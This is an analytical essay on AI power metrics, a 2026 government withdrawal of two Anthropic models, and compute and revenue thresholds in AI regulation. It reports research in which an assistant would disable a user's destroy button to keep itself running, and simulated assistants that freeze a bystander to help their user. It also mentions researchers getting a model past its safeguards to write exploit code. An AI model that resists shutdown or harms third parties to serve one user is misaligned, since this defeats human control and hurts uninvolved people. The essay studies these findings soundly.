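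The assistant asks for confirmation for similar reasons. If a user gives the wrong command 10% of the time and *γ* is 0.99, asking once raises *C* from about 0.89 to 0.96. Asking twice lowers it slightly, because the user can also make mistakes when confirming.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, tested an earlier version in a small grid where a locked door separated a simulated person from the square they wanted to reach. The robot wasn't told which square that was, and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. This is encouraging, but in such a small grid almost any reasonable list of goals would favour opening the door.

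In one of the later examples, the user has a button that pauses the assistant and another that destroys it. More worryingly, Heitzig and Potham find that the assistant would usually leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, since a user without an assistant can attain fewer goals. Pettit would probably object that this user depends on the assistant's goodwill. Individual power takes the assistant's present behaviour as given, so it can be high for someone whose assistant could stop helping at any moment.

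### How the measures fit together

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues link these measures in a chain of inequalities:

*B* ≤ I(*G*; *ξ*) ≤ I(*A* → *ξ*) ≤ *E*

*G* is the user's goal, *A* is the user's actions, and *ξ* is the whole sequence of states that follows. Empowerment, *E*, is the most information the user's actions could carry into the sequence. I(*A* → *ξ*) is the information they actually carry, given how the user behaves, so it can't be greater than *E*. Goal revelation, I(*G*; *ξ*), can't be greater than I(*A* → *ξ*), because the goal affects the world only through the user's actions.

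*B* is a minimum that follows from individual power. If people usually get what they want, an observer can guess their goals from what they got, and *B* is the amount of information that such guesses guarantee. This step assumes that the goals exclude one another and that the observer initially considers them equally likely.

For a user who always does the same thing in pursuit of the same goal, the examples give these results in bits, with *ζ* = 1:

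| | *B* | Goal revelation | Information carried | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the switches work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| The doors work | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.7 |
| Drinks machine | 0.53 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Drinks machine with swapped wires | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

High individual power therefore guarantees a certain amount of revelation and empowerment, but high empowerment guarantees nothing about what the user can attain.

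Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each to see how often the measures disagree in less contrived cases. In each state the user had eight actions, which led with random probabilities to five possible outcomes, each a possible goal. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, average revelation was 0.497 and average *B* was 0.274. Empowerment and revelation were highest in the same state in 57.8% of the environments, and revelation and *B* were in 41.8%.

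Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this to a coin flip, which is too pessimistic because two random picks from 50 states would agree only 2% of the time. Disagreements between the measures were usually small, and the state with the highest *B* ranked on average at the 96th percentile for revelation. But the simulation left out the two things that cause the worst disagreements, useless switches and swapped wires. Agreement also fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew, and real assistants offer far more than eight actions.

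A regulator couldn't calculate individual power for a real assistant without a model of everything the user might do and what would follow. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose something more practical as a way to watch for gradual disempowerment. It uses two numbers from a company's logs: how often users get what they were after, and how often they would have got it by chance. If there are eight possible goals, users succeed 75% of the time and chance would give 12.5%, revelation must be at least

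0.75 log<sub>2</sub>(0.75/0.125) + 0.25 log<sub>2</sub>(0.25/0.875) ≈ 1.49 bits

However, the formula also gives about 0.19 bits if users never succeed, because consistent failure reveals something about their goals too. A regulator would do better to look at the two percentages directly. Even then, someone has to record what each user wanted, and the company has an incentive to record goals that its product happened to meet.

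### Four bits between two people

An assistant that serves several people has to weigh one person's power against another's. Heitzig and Potham combine everyone's individual power into a single figure:

*P* = −log<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>*h*</sub> 2<sup>−*ξI<sub>h</sub>*</sup>

Here *I<sub>h</sub>* is the power of person *h*, and *ξ* in this formula is a positive number that determines how much inequality matters. Suppose *ξ* is 1. If Ana and Ben have 2 bits each, *P* = −log<sub>2</sub>(1/4 + 1/4) = 1. If Ana has 4 bits and Ben has none, *P* = −log<sub>2</sub>(1/16 + 1) ≈ −0.09. They have four bits between them in both cases, but the equal split scores much higher. Giving Ana more would barely help, because *P* can't rise above 0 while Ben has no power.

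In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham choose *ξ* = 1 to protect a person's last choice. If Ana and Ben have 1 bit each and Ben loses his, nothing the assistant gives Ana can make up for it. But this protection holds only against gains to one other person. If Ana, Ben and Carla have 1 bit each, *P* is about −0.58. If Ben loses his bit and the other two go up to 3 bits each, *P* rises to about −0.32, so the assistant would make the trade. Protecting Ben against gains to a million other people would require a *ξ* of about 20, and *P* would then depend almost entirely on whoever had the least power.

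### Helping one person at another's expense

Most assistants serve one user and ignore everyone else nearby. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (first titled *When Empowerment Disempowers*), Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects a bystander. They simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a 5-by-5 grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal that moved once they reached it, and boxes could block their way.

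The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to work out the user's goal and help with it. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. Instead of looking for the true maximum, they estimated how much a person's next move affected where that person was three steps later. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment, in 100 random layouts for each row:

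| What the assistant can do | It maximises the user's empowerment | It infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues count any loss to the bystander, however small. An assistant that affected the bystander purely by chance would therefore show a loss in about half the layouts, so most of these figures are less alarming than they look. The exception is the 96% figure, which comes from assistants that repeatedly froze the bystander, probably because someone else moving around made it harder to get the user to the goal. The assistants that maximised empowerment already treated the bystander's movements as random and had less to gain by interfering.

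Whether the bystander counts as disempowered also depends on the comparison. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no use for that corner. Yang and colleagues count this as disempowerment because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box. But the bystander lost nothing compared with having no assistant.

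In a further test of 110 layouts, an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106. This rate was far higher than in the first experiment, so the results depend heavily on the layouts. When the assistant maximised the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander gained in 52% of the 106 layouts and saw no significant change in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. Someone has to decide how much of the user's success to give up for the bystander, and the assistant's maker will usually be under pressure to favour the user, who is its customer.

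### Pendulums and flocks

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, studied groups in which every agent seeks empowerment at once. In their model, each agent's actions are a signal to its own future, and the other agents' actions are noise that drowns out that signal.

In the first experiment, an elastic cord joined the tips of two pendulums. Each pendulum could turn its own hinge and was controlled to maximise its empowerment, meaning its influence over its own angle. When one was much stronger, it usually stood upright and held the other down. When they were about equally strong, both could stand up together, though each then generally had less empowerment than a pendulum that dominated its partner. If one was controlled to increase the other's empowerment instead of its own, the other could stand up even when it was too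 weak to do so alone.

The second experiment used a flock of 125 simulated agents. Under the standard rule, in which each agent turns towards the average direction of its neighbours, they soon all moved the same way. Their average empowerment fell, because an agent surrounded by others going north can't easily go anywhere else. When each agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. Its alignment stayed near 0, on a scale where 1 means that everyone moves the same way, compared with almost 1 under the standard rule. In a flock of 100 where all the other agents served a single leader, they lined up with one another and the leader went the opposite way.

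These are simple simulated systems, but they show a limitation of measuring power one agent at a time. A flock that moves together looks weak because none of its members can change direction alone. By the same measure, workers who bind themselves to a strike vote have each lost empowerment, even though the union may now be able to close the factory.

### When the user is a firm

Heitzig and Potham's *P* has a term for each human but none for firms. In a footnote, they suggest the alternative of calculating a group's collective power from the goals its members could attain together, and including groups in the total. But ten people can form 1,023 groups, so someone would have to decide which ones to include. The measure would also need a list of each group's possible goals and a model of how the group behaves.

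The choice of whose power to count can reverse the result. Suppose a manager and three employees can each attain four goals, so each has 2 bits. The firm then buys an assistant that draws up the staff schedule. The manager can now choose among 16 arrangements, while the employees must work the hours they are given, which leaves them with 0 bits. If the firm is the user and the manager acts for it, the user's power has doubled from 2 bits to 4, and the assistant's maker could truthfully advertise this. If we count all four people, with *ξ* = 1, *P* has fallen from 0 to about −1.6.

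List and Pettit's conditions for a group agent offer one way to choose. A firm with settled procedures for forming judgements and acting on them could count as a holder with goals of its own, but a loose crowd of customers couldn't. We would still have to decide whether to count the employees as holders too, or to treat them as parts of the firm, as Ana and her assistant at the archive were parts of one holder.

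If the AI system only carries out the manager's choices, we can compare the firm's power with and without it. The same difficulty arises if the system also decides which 16 arrangements the manager sees, because it is then part of how the firm makes decisions, and the user and the assistant are no longer clearly separate.

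## The June 2026 withdrawal of two Anthropic models: power that belongs to an office

A firm with a very capable AI system may still have little say over who can use it. The US Commerce Department was able to get Anthropic's two most advanced models withdrawn without needing a model of its own. It sent the company a letter on 12 June 2026, and within hours Anthropic had switched off both models for every customer worldwide.

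### A voluntary framework and a compulsory letter

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework for AI models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and would work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to qualify. Section 3(c) states that nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

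On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

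Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter of 12 June, which required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including its own employees in the United States (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of organisations (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

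Also on 26 June, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said that the government had asked for this and that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

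These events are well documented, but the two sides disagree about what led to the letter. An official told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called the weakness grave and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that other public models could do the same things.

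Whether the United States now has a licensing system for AI models has to be inferred. Adam Conner, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), thinks it has a "de facto" one, but notes that the administration had still not published its framework in October, so it was unclear which models it covered. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reposted CNBC report, says that a White House official denied that the government approves releases.

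The best evidence for Conner's view is congressional testimony by Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department responsible for export controls. He said companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route (S&P Global, 2026). That sounds like a threat, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI agreed out of fear, since delaying a launch costs less than recalling a product, and OpenAI was already discussing its plans with the government.

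### Changing someone's duties with a letter

In a 1913 article, the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished several things that lawyers had been calling "rights". One of them is legal power, the ability to change legal relations, such as people's rights and duties, by a voluntary act. If Ana owns a bicycle, Ben has a duty not to ride off on it. If she sells it to him, he may ride it, and she has a duty to leave it alone. The sale changes their duties without making either of them stronger or more skilful.

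In Hohfeld's terms, a person has a liability if someone else can change their legal position, and an immunity against anyone who can't. Liability in this sense doesn't mean owing damages. Ben can't sell Ana's bicycle without her permission, so she has an immunity against him in that respect.

Before 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic was free to let a customer in France use Fable 5. After that, if the letter was valid, the company had a duty not to do so without a licence. Lutnick had the power to impose this duty because he was commerce secretary, just as a member of the Council of Ministers had votes because he held a seat. The power didn't depend on his knowing anything about AI, and he would lose it on leaving office.

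Section 3(c) limits only what that section of the order authorises, though it might look like an immunity for developers. Under section 5, departments keep the powers they already have under other laws, and the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. Lutnick relied on a 2018 export-control law and its regulations, so the order didn't stop him.

It is less clear whether those laws gave him the power. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau itself treated remote access to software as something other than an export. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, yet he applied it to foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who sends a prompt and gets an answer never receives the technology itself. Commerce could reply that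 a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the government's authority plausible, partly because some of the models' answers might count as controlled technology. He also notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because existing law didn't cover it. The critics seem to have the better argument about remote access. If they are right, Lutnick never had the legal power to issue this order, and Hohfeld's concept explains what he claimed to be doing but not why the models went offline anyway.

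The letter also had effects beyond the duties it imposed. It didn't bar Anthropic from serving American citizens, who lost access only because the company couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. A developer that checked its users' passports could have kept its American customers. An official's power to act through such a letter therefore depends partly on the receiving company's records.

### Why a grade matters

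Thomas Wartenberg offers an explanation of why a letter can work. In *The Forms of Power* (1990), he considers a teacher who grades a student. Being able to give an F gives the teacher power over the student only because colleges and employers pay attention to grades. If they all stopped, the teacher could still write an F, but the student could ignore it. Wartenberg calls these third parties peripheral agents, a term Gädeke later used in her account of domination. They needn't know the teacher or want to help, as long as they act in line with the grade and control things the student needs.

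Lutnick depended on the courts in much the same way. Refusing to comply would have brought financial and civil penalties, according to Axios, and PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* relays a Bloomberg report that the letter also threatened criminal charges. Such threats depend on prosecutors to bring cases and judges to convict. Before the letter, an article in Just Security had predicted that courts would immediately stop any permit scheme without a plausible legal basis. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports. No judge ruled on the letter, so for two and a half weeks it worked because of what people expected courts to do.

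Lutnick also needed Anthropic's staff, since nobody at Commerce could switch off the models. The company complied while publicly disagreeing with the order. If its executives had refused, officials could have pressured the cloud providers. Anthropic sells access to Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, and all three would probably have cooperated because they have a lot to lose in a fight with the government. Amazon had also found the weakness, and Rozenshtein describes it as a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power.

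Customers' cooperation mattered much less, because the models ran on servers that a few companies controlled. If Anthropic had published the models' weights, which are the numbers needed to run a copy, anyone with enough computing power could have run one, and Lutnick would have needed the cooperation of everyone who had downloaded the weights.

Abizadeh remarks that almost all social power depends on other people's conduct, so listing the third parties Lutnick depended on doesn't show that his power was unusually fragile. To judge that, we have to ask what would have happened if each group had behaved differently. A judge could have ended the ban in a day by suspending the letter, and executives could have kept the models running for at least a while by defying it, but customers could not have ended the ban by complaining.

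The judge also depends on third parties, because a fine has little effect unless banks and court officers help collect it. All of them cooperate partly because they expect the others to, like the neighbours in Ingham and Lovett's game.

As with Dahl's professor, the administration's power depended on the means it used. Anthropic turned down the request to pause but obeyed the letter. Two weeks later, OpenAI complied with a request alone. Requests may have become more effective because everyone had seen what could follow a refusal, although no official had gained legal power in the meantime. Comparing two companies in different situations can't establish this, but Kessler's testimony would lead us to expect it.

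### Lutnick, his office or the state

If Lutnick had resigned on 13 June, the licence requirement would have stayed in force, and his successor could have kept or withdrawn it. The successor would have had the same legal power, though perhaps not the same wish to use it. Even Conner, a strong critic, accepts in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that another administration might have done something similar. But he argues that this administration's record of punishing its enemies makes the power more dangerous in its hands.

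In practice, a different secretary could have had less power. The president can dismiss a cabinet secretary, so one who had lost the president's support couldn't count on such a letter staying in force. This difference comes from the secretary's relations with other people and has little to do with talent. Some practical power also passes from one secretary to the next, because AI companies will remember what happened in June 2026 whoever holds the office.

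We could also say that the state held the power. Courts and prosecutors would then be parts of the holder, like Ana's assistant at the archive, and the power would depend less on outsiders. But it's doubtful that the US government had the common judgement about Anthropic that List and Pettit require of a group agent. According to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in March, while Commerce maintained an agreement to test its models before release. Kessler also testified that the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review applications for export licences, don't have to approve letters of this kind. Crediting the whole state with the power would suggest that those departments had a say.

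The office seems the best answer for someone who wants to limit this power, because a law can change what an office may do, whoever occupies it. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the American advocacy group ARI proposes that named senior officials should be able to halt dangerous AI activities in an emergency. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under that rule, the June order would have ended on 15 June unless the government had gone to court. The court would be the kind of outside check Pettit asks for.

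It can be hard to tell from outside which office to limit. Six days after the letter, four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask who in the administration would decide whether to restore access, and by what criteria (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Lutnick eventually announced the decision, but the White House offices that approached OpenAI don't issue export licences.

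### One model, different users

Someone who measured only what Anthropic's models could do would have missed nearly all of this. The table shows which customers could use them:

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small group of partners |
| After the letter of 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Organisations that Commerce had listed |
| 1 July | The public | A set of US organisations |

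The underlying model was the same in both columns. Anthropic added a new filter before Fable 5 returned, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but the model's abilities don't explain why it had no users on 13 June. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A ranking by capability would have put Anthropic near the top and left out Lutnick's office.

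A capability test might not have identified the models that Commerce restricted, either. Anthropic reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the code that exploited one of them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the result covers only what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do. A wider test might well have identified the underlying model. But Rozenshtein mentions reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities, so a high score alone probably wouldn't have led to a letter.

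Such a test would also fail to show that an office can give access as well as take it away. The list of 26 June determined which organisations could use Mythos 5 to defend themselves while others waited. Conner worries that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened. But an official who can decide who uses the strongest models gains power as those models improve, and a limit that applies only to developers would not restrict that official.

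## Compute, revenue and capability thresholds in AI rules

Lutnick's letter named one company and two models, but a general law has to describe the developers it covers. Most AI laws do this with numerical thresholds. Lawmakers have mostly based these on the computation used to train a model and its developer's revenue, because both are easier to determine than the model's capabilities. AI companies have also written their own thresholds, which are meant to measure capabilities more directly.

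### Europe's line at 10<sup>25</sup> operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

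Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take about 5,300 chips ten weeks, and 10<sup>26</sup>, the figure California uses, would take about 53,000 chips the same time.

The European figure creates only a presumption. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the figure. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, results on capability tests, number of registered users and reach in the European market. The Act presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

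The annex therefore mixes facts about a model with facts about how widely it is used. A model could qualify largely because thousands of businesses use it. But these criteria matter only below the compute threshold, since the Act presumes systemic risk above it however few users a model has. The annex also gives the criteria no weights, so a company below the threshold can't calculate in advance whether its model will qualify.

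### The case for counting compute

Heim and Koessler thought that compute was the most suitable metric available for a threshold in 2024, because it is easy to calculate and a developer can estimate it before training starts. A cloud provider can also check the figure without learning the developer's secrets, and the calculation is the same for every developer.

They also thought that a compute threshold was hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute will usually get a weaker model. Ben lost nothing by leaving a key with his cousin, but a developer who stayed below 10<sup>25</sup> operations would give up some of the ability that the rule was meant to address.

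It is less certain whether compute tracks the feared ability. Researchers have found scaling laws, regular relationships between a model's training compute and how well it predicts new data. Models that predict better tend to be more capable, but ability sometimes rises in jumps. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions could barely do arithmetic until performance rose sharply at about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> training operations.

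For this reason, Heim and Koessler recommended using compute only as an initial filter. Regulators would use it to choose which models to examine, and would use tests of ability to help decide what the developer had to do. This is a sensible way to use a count of resources. Someone would commit Morriss's vehicle fallacy only by later treating the count as a measure of the danger itself.

### What has weakened it

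In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, use it to show that a training threshold leaves out the computation a model uses while answering, even though more of that computation improves its performance on many tasks. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Other developers soon adopted the same approach.

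What a model can do therefore depends partly on how much computation someone is willing to use to run it. A regulator could add this computation to the total, but the total would then rise with the number of users and measure popularity as well as ability. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that a widely used system can eventually use far more computation to answer users than it took to train.

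Developers can also use distillation, training a small model on the answers of a larger one. Suppose a company spends 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations on a large model and 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> on a small one that learns from it. The small model may be nearly as good at the tasks it was trained to copy. The large model puts the company over California's threshold, but a rival could train a similar small model without crossing it by buying enough of the large model's answers through an ordinary account.

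Better training methods have a similar effect. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that improved algorithms are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that rate, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would need only 10<sup>25</sup> in two and a half years. But a fixed threshold can also come to cover too many models, because computation gets cheaper. Mondaq reports a projection of about 30 models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Heim and Koessler recognized that it wasn't obvious whether a threshold should move up or down over time.

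There is also no agreed way to count training compute. For example, a developer might use 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on the main training run, 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> on reinforcement learning and fine-tuning afterwards, and 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> on generating artificial training data, and the total depends on which of these are included.

| Way of counting | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|
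| Heim and Koessler's proposal | The main run | 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| California's law | The main run and later training | 9.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| The EU Act's explanatory text | All of these and the artificial data | 10.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

Only the European method puts this model above 10<sup>26</sup>. The EU's own threshold is 10<sup>25</sup>, so the model would exceed it in any case. Heim and Koessler left out later training partly because it usually took about 1% as much compute as the main run. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, it took perhaps 10 to 20% of the total by 2025, and many people expected that share to grow.

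Ball and Ramakrishnan list harder cases. A training run may crash and restart, repeating some of the work. A model may keep learning while people use it. A model above the threshold may discover a better design, which the developer then uses to train a new model below it. A legislature could settle each question, but two states might settle them differently. A developer near the threshold would have a reason to prefer whichever answer exempted it, and could avoid the rule this way without losing any ability.

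### California adds the size of the company

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses both compute and revenue thresholds. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

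All frontier developers must publish basic information about their new models and report critical safety incidents to the state government within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state government summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

An affiliate is anyone who directly or indirectly controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. This definition closes the gap that the cleaning firm exposed in the landlord's rule, since a company can't get below $500 million by dividing its sales among subsidiaries. The definition doesn't cover a partner without control. If a laboratory earns $50 million and relies on a minority investor worth a trillion dollars, only the $50 million counts toward the threshold.

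Revenue is also a strange measure of what an AI developer can do. A company that has raised $5 billion but sells nothing has no revenue, so it avoids the heavier duties even if it has the best model. A supermarket chain that trained one very large model would face those duties immediately, because the law also counts revenue from groceries. A revenue threshold makes sense if the aim is to spare companies that can't afford the paperwork. As a measure of power, revenue shows that a company has resources and that people pay it, but not whether those people could go elsewhere.

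Two other states have followed California. New York's RAISE Act requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to register by 1 January 2027 and report incidents within 72 hours, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Illinois has a similar law that starts in 2027. The governor signed it in July 2026, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). All three states let developers meet some duties by following equivalent federal standards, but Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by September, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

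People disagree about where to set a federal threshold. ARI proposes covering developers that have trained a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. In October 2026, a draft bill with a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations was circulating in Congress. David Sacks said that Anthropic had written it and that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). If computation keeps getting cheaper, he is probably right that a fixed threshold at that level would reach much smaller companies. A spending condition like ARI's would exclude many of them.

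An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covered, which is quicker than passing a new law. According to the California State Assembly, amendments replaced this power with annual recommendations to the legislature. The California Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, whether the definitions are simple, and whether outsiders can verify them. The list doesn't mention evasion, although a definition that outsiders can verify is usually harder to evade.

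### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer what they call an entity-based trigger, a threshold that doesn't mention models. In their sample law, a developer qualifies if it spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to do so this year. The figure is only an illustration, and they would also consider a trigger based on compute spending.

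The main argument for regulating AI companies rather than individual models is that models change much faster than companies. A legislator may struggle to keep up with training methods but can usually find out which five or ten companies spend the most. American law treats banks and drugs differently for a similar reason. A regulator can approve one drug at a time because a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Banks' products change constantly, and a failure anywhere in a bank can quickly make a safe product risky, so many rules apply to the bank as a whole.

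Some of the risks don't come from any single model, either. A foreign government might steal the design for a better training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that keep a developer's models secure. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with one model that can act skilfully on its own but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and another that has the knowledge but is much less capable. The two could be dangerous together even if each passed a safety test. Testing them separately would miss this, just as assessing mill owners separately would miss an agreement between them.

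One objection is that a company could split its spending among several legal entities to stay under a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators have long had ways of treating companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. This reply is convincing for subsidiaries, but less so for independent companies that share research or for a developer that calls part of its research "product development".

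A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend little. A rival might need only a few million dollars to distill a large model, and someone who stole one would need even less. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that an entity-based rule might then be inadequate, and say they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They still think the biggest developers would need their own rules, because new risks are likely to appear there first. In SB 53's findings, the legislature similarly acknowledges that models from smaller companies may one day require further legislation.

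The entity-based trigger also brings the holder's aims back into the test. The sample law counts research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a model that can reason across many fields about as well as a person. Including foreseeable aims helps because a regulator needn't prove what the executives wanted. But a company's plans to spend $1 billion exist mainly in its own budgets and its managers' minds, and the company can change them late in the year.

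Other proposals use more than one figure. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, lists a valuation above $10 billion, $1 billion in capital raised, $500 million in annual research spending, $500 million in AI revenue, 10<sup>26</sup> operations and 500 AI staff. It would cover the company with $5 billion and no sales. A separate requirement concerns what the developer's systems can do.

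### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

SB 53 uses compute and revenue to determine which developers must measure their models' abilities, but lets those developers choose how to measure them. It requires them to write their own capability thresholds by describing how they decide whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is met if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models.

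Five days earlier METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had published its own findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

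The main evidence was an index that combines models' scores on many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's estimate that the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

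METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI had raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level, and other changes accounted for the rest. So it matters whether a threshold refers to the total speed-up or only to the part that AI caused. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the private version of the same report that the overall figure was plausibly above 2. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private report implied 1.97.

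No measurement of this kind can distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anyone writing such a threshold must specify whether a developer crosses it when the best estimate reaches 2 or when the top of the plausible range does. In METR's figures for October, the best estimate of 1.9 would be below the threshold, but the top of the range, 2.8, would be well above it. METR took the more cautious approach in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already.

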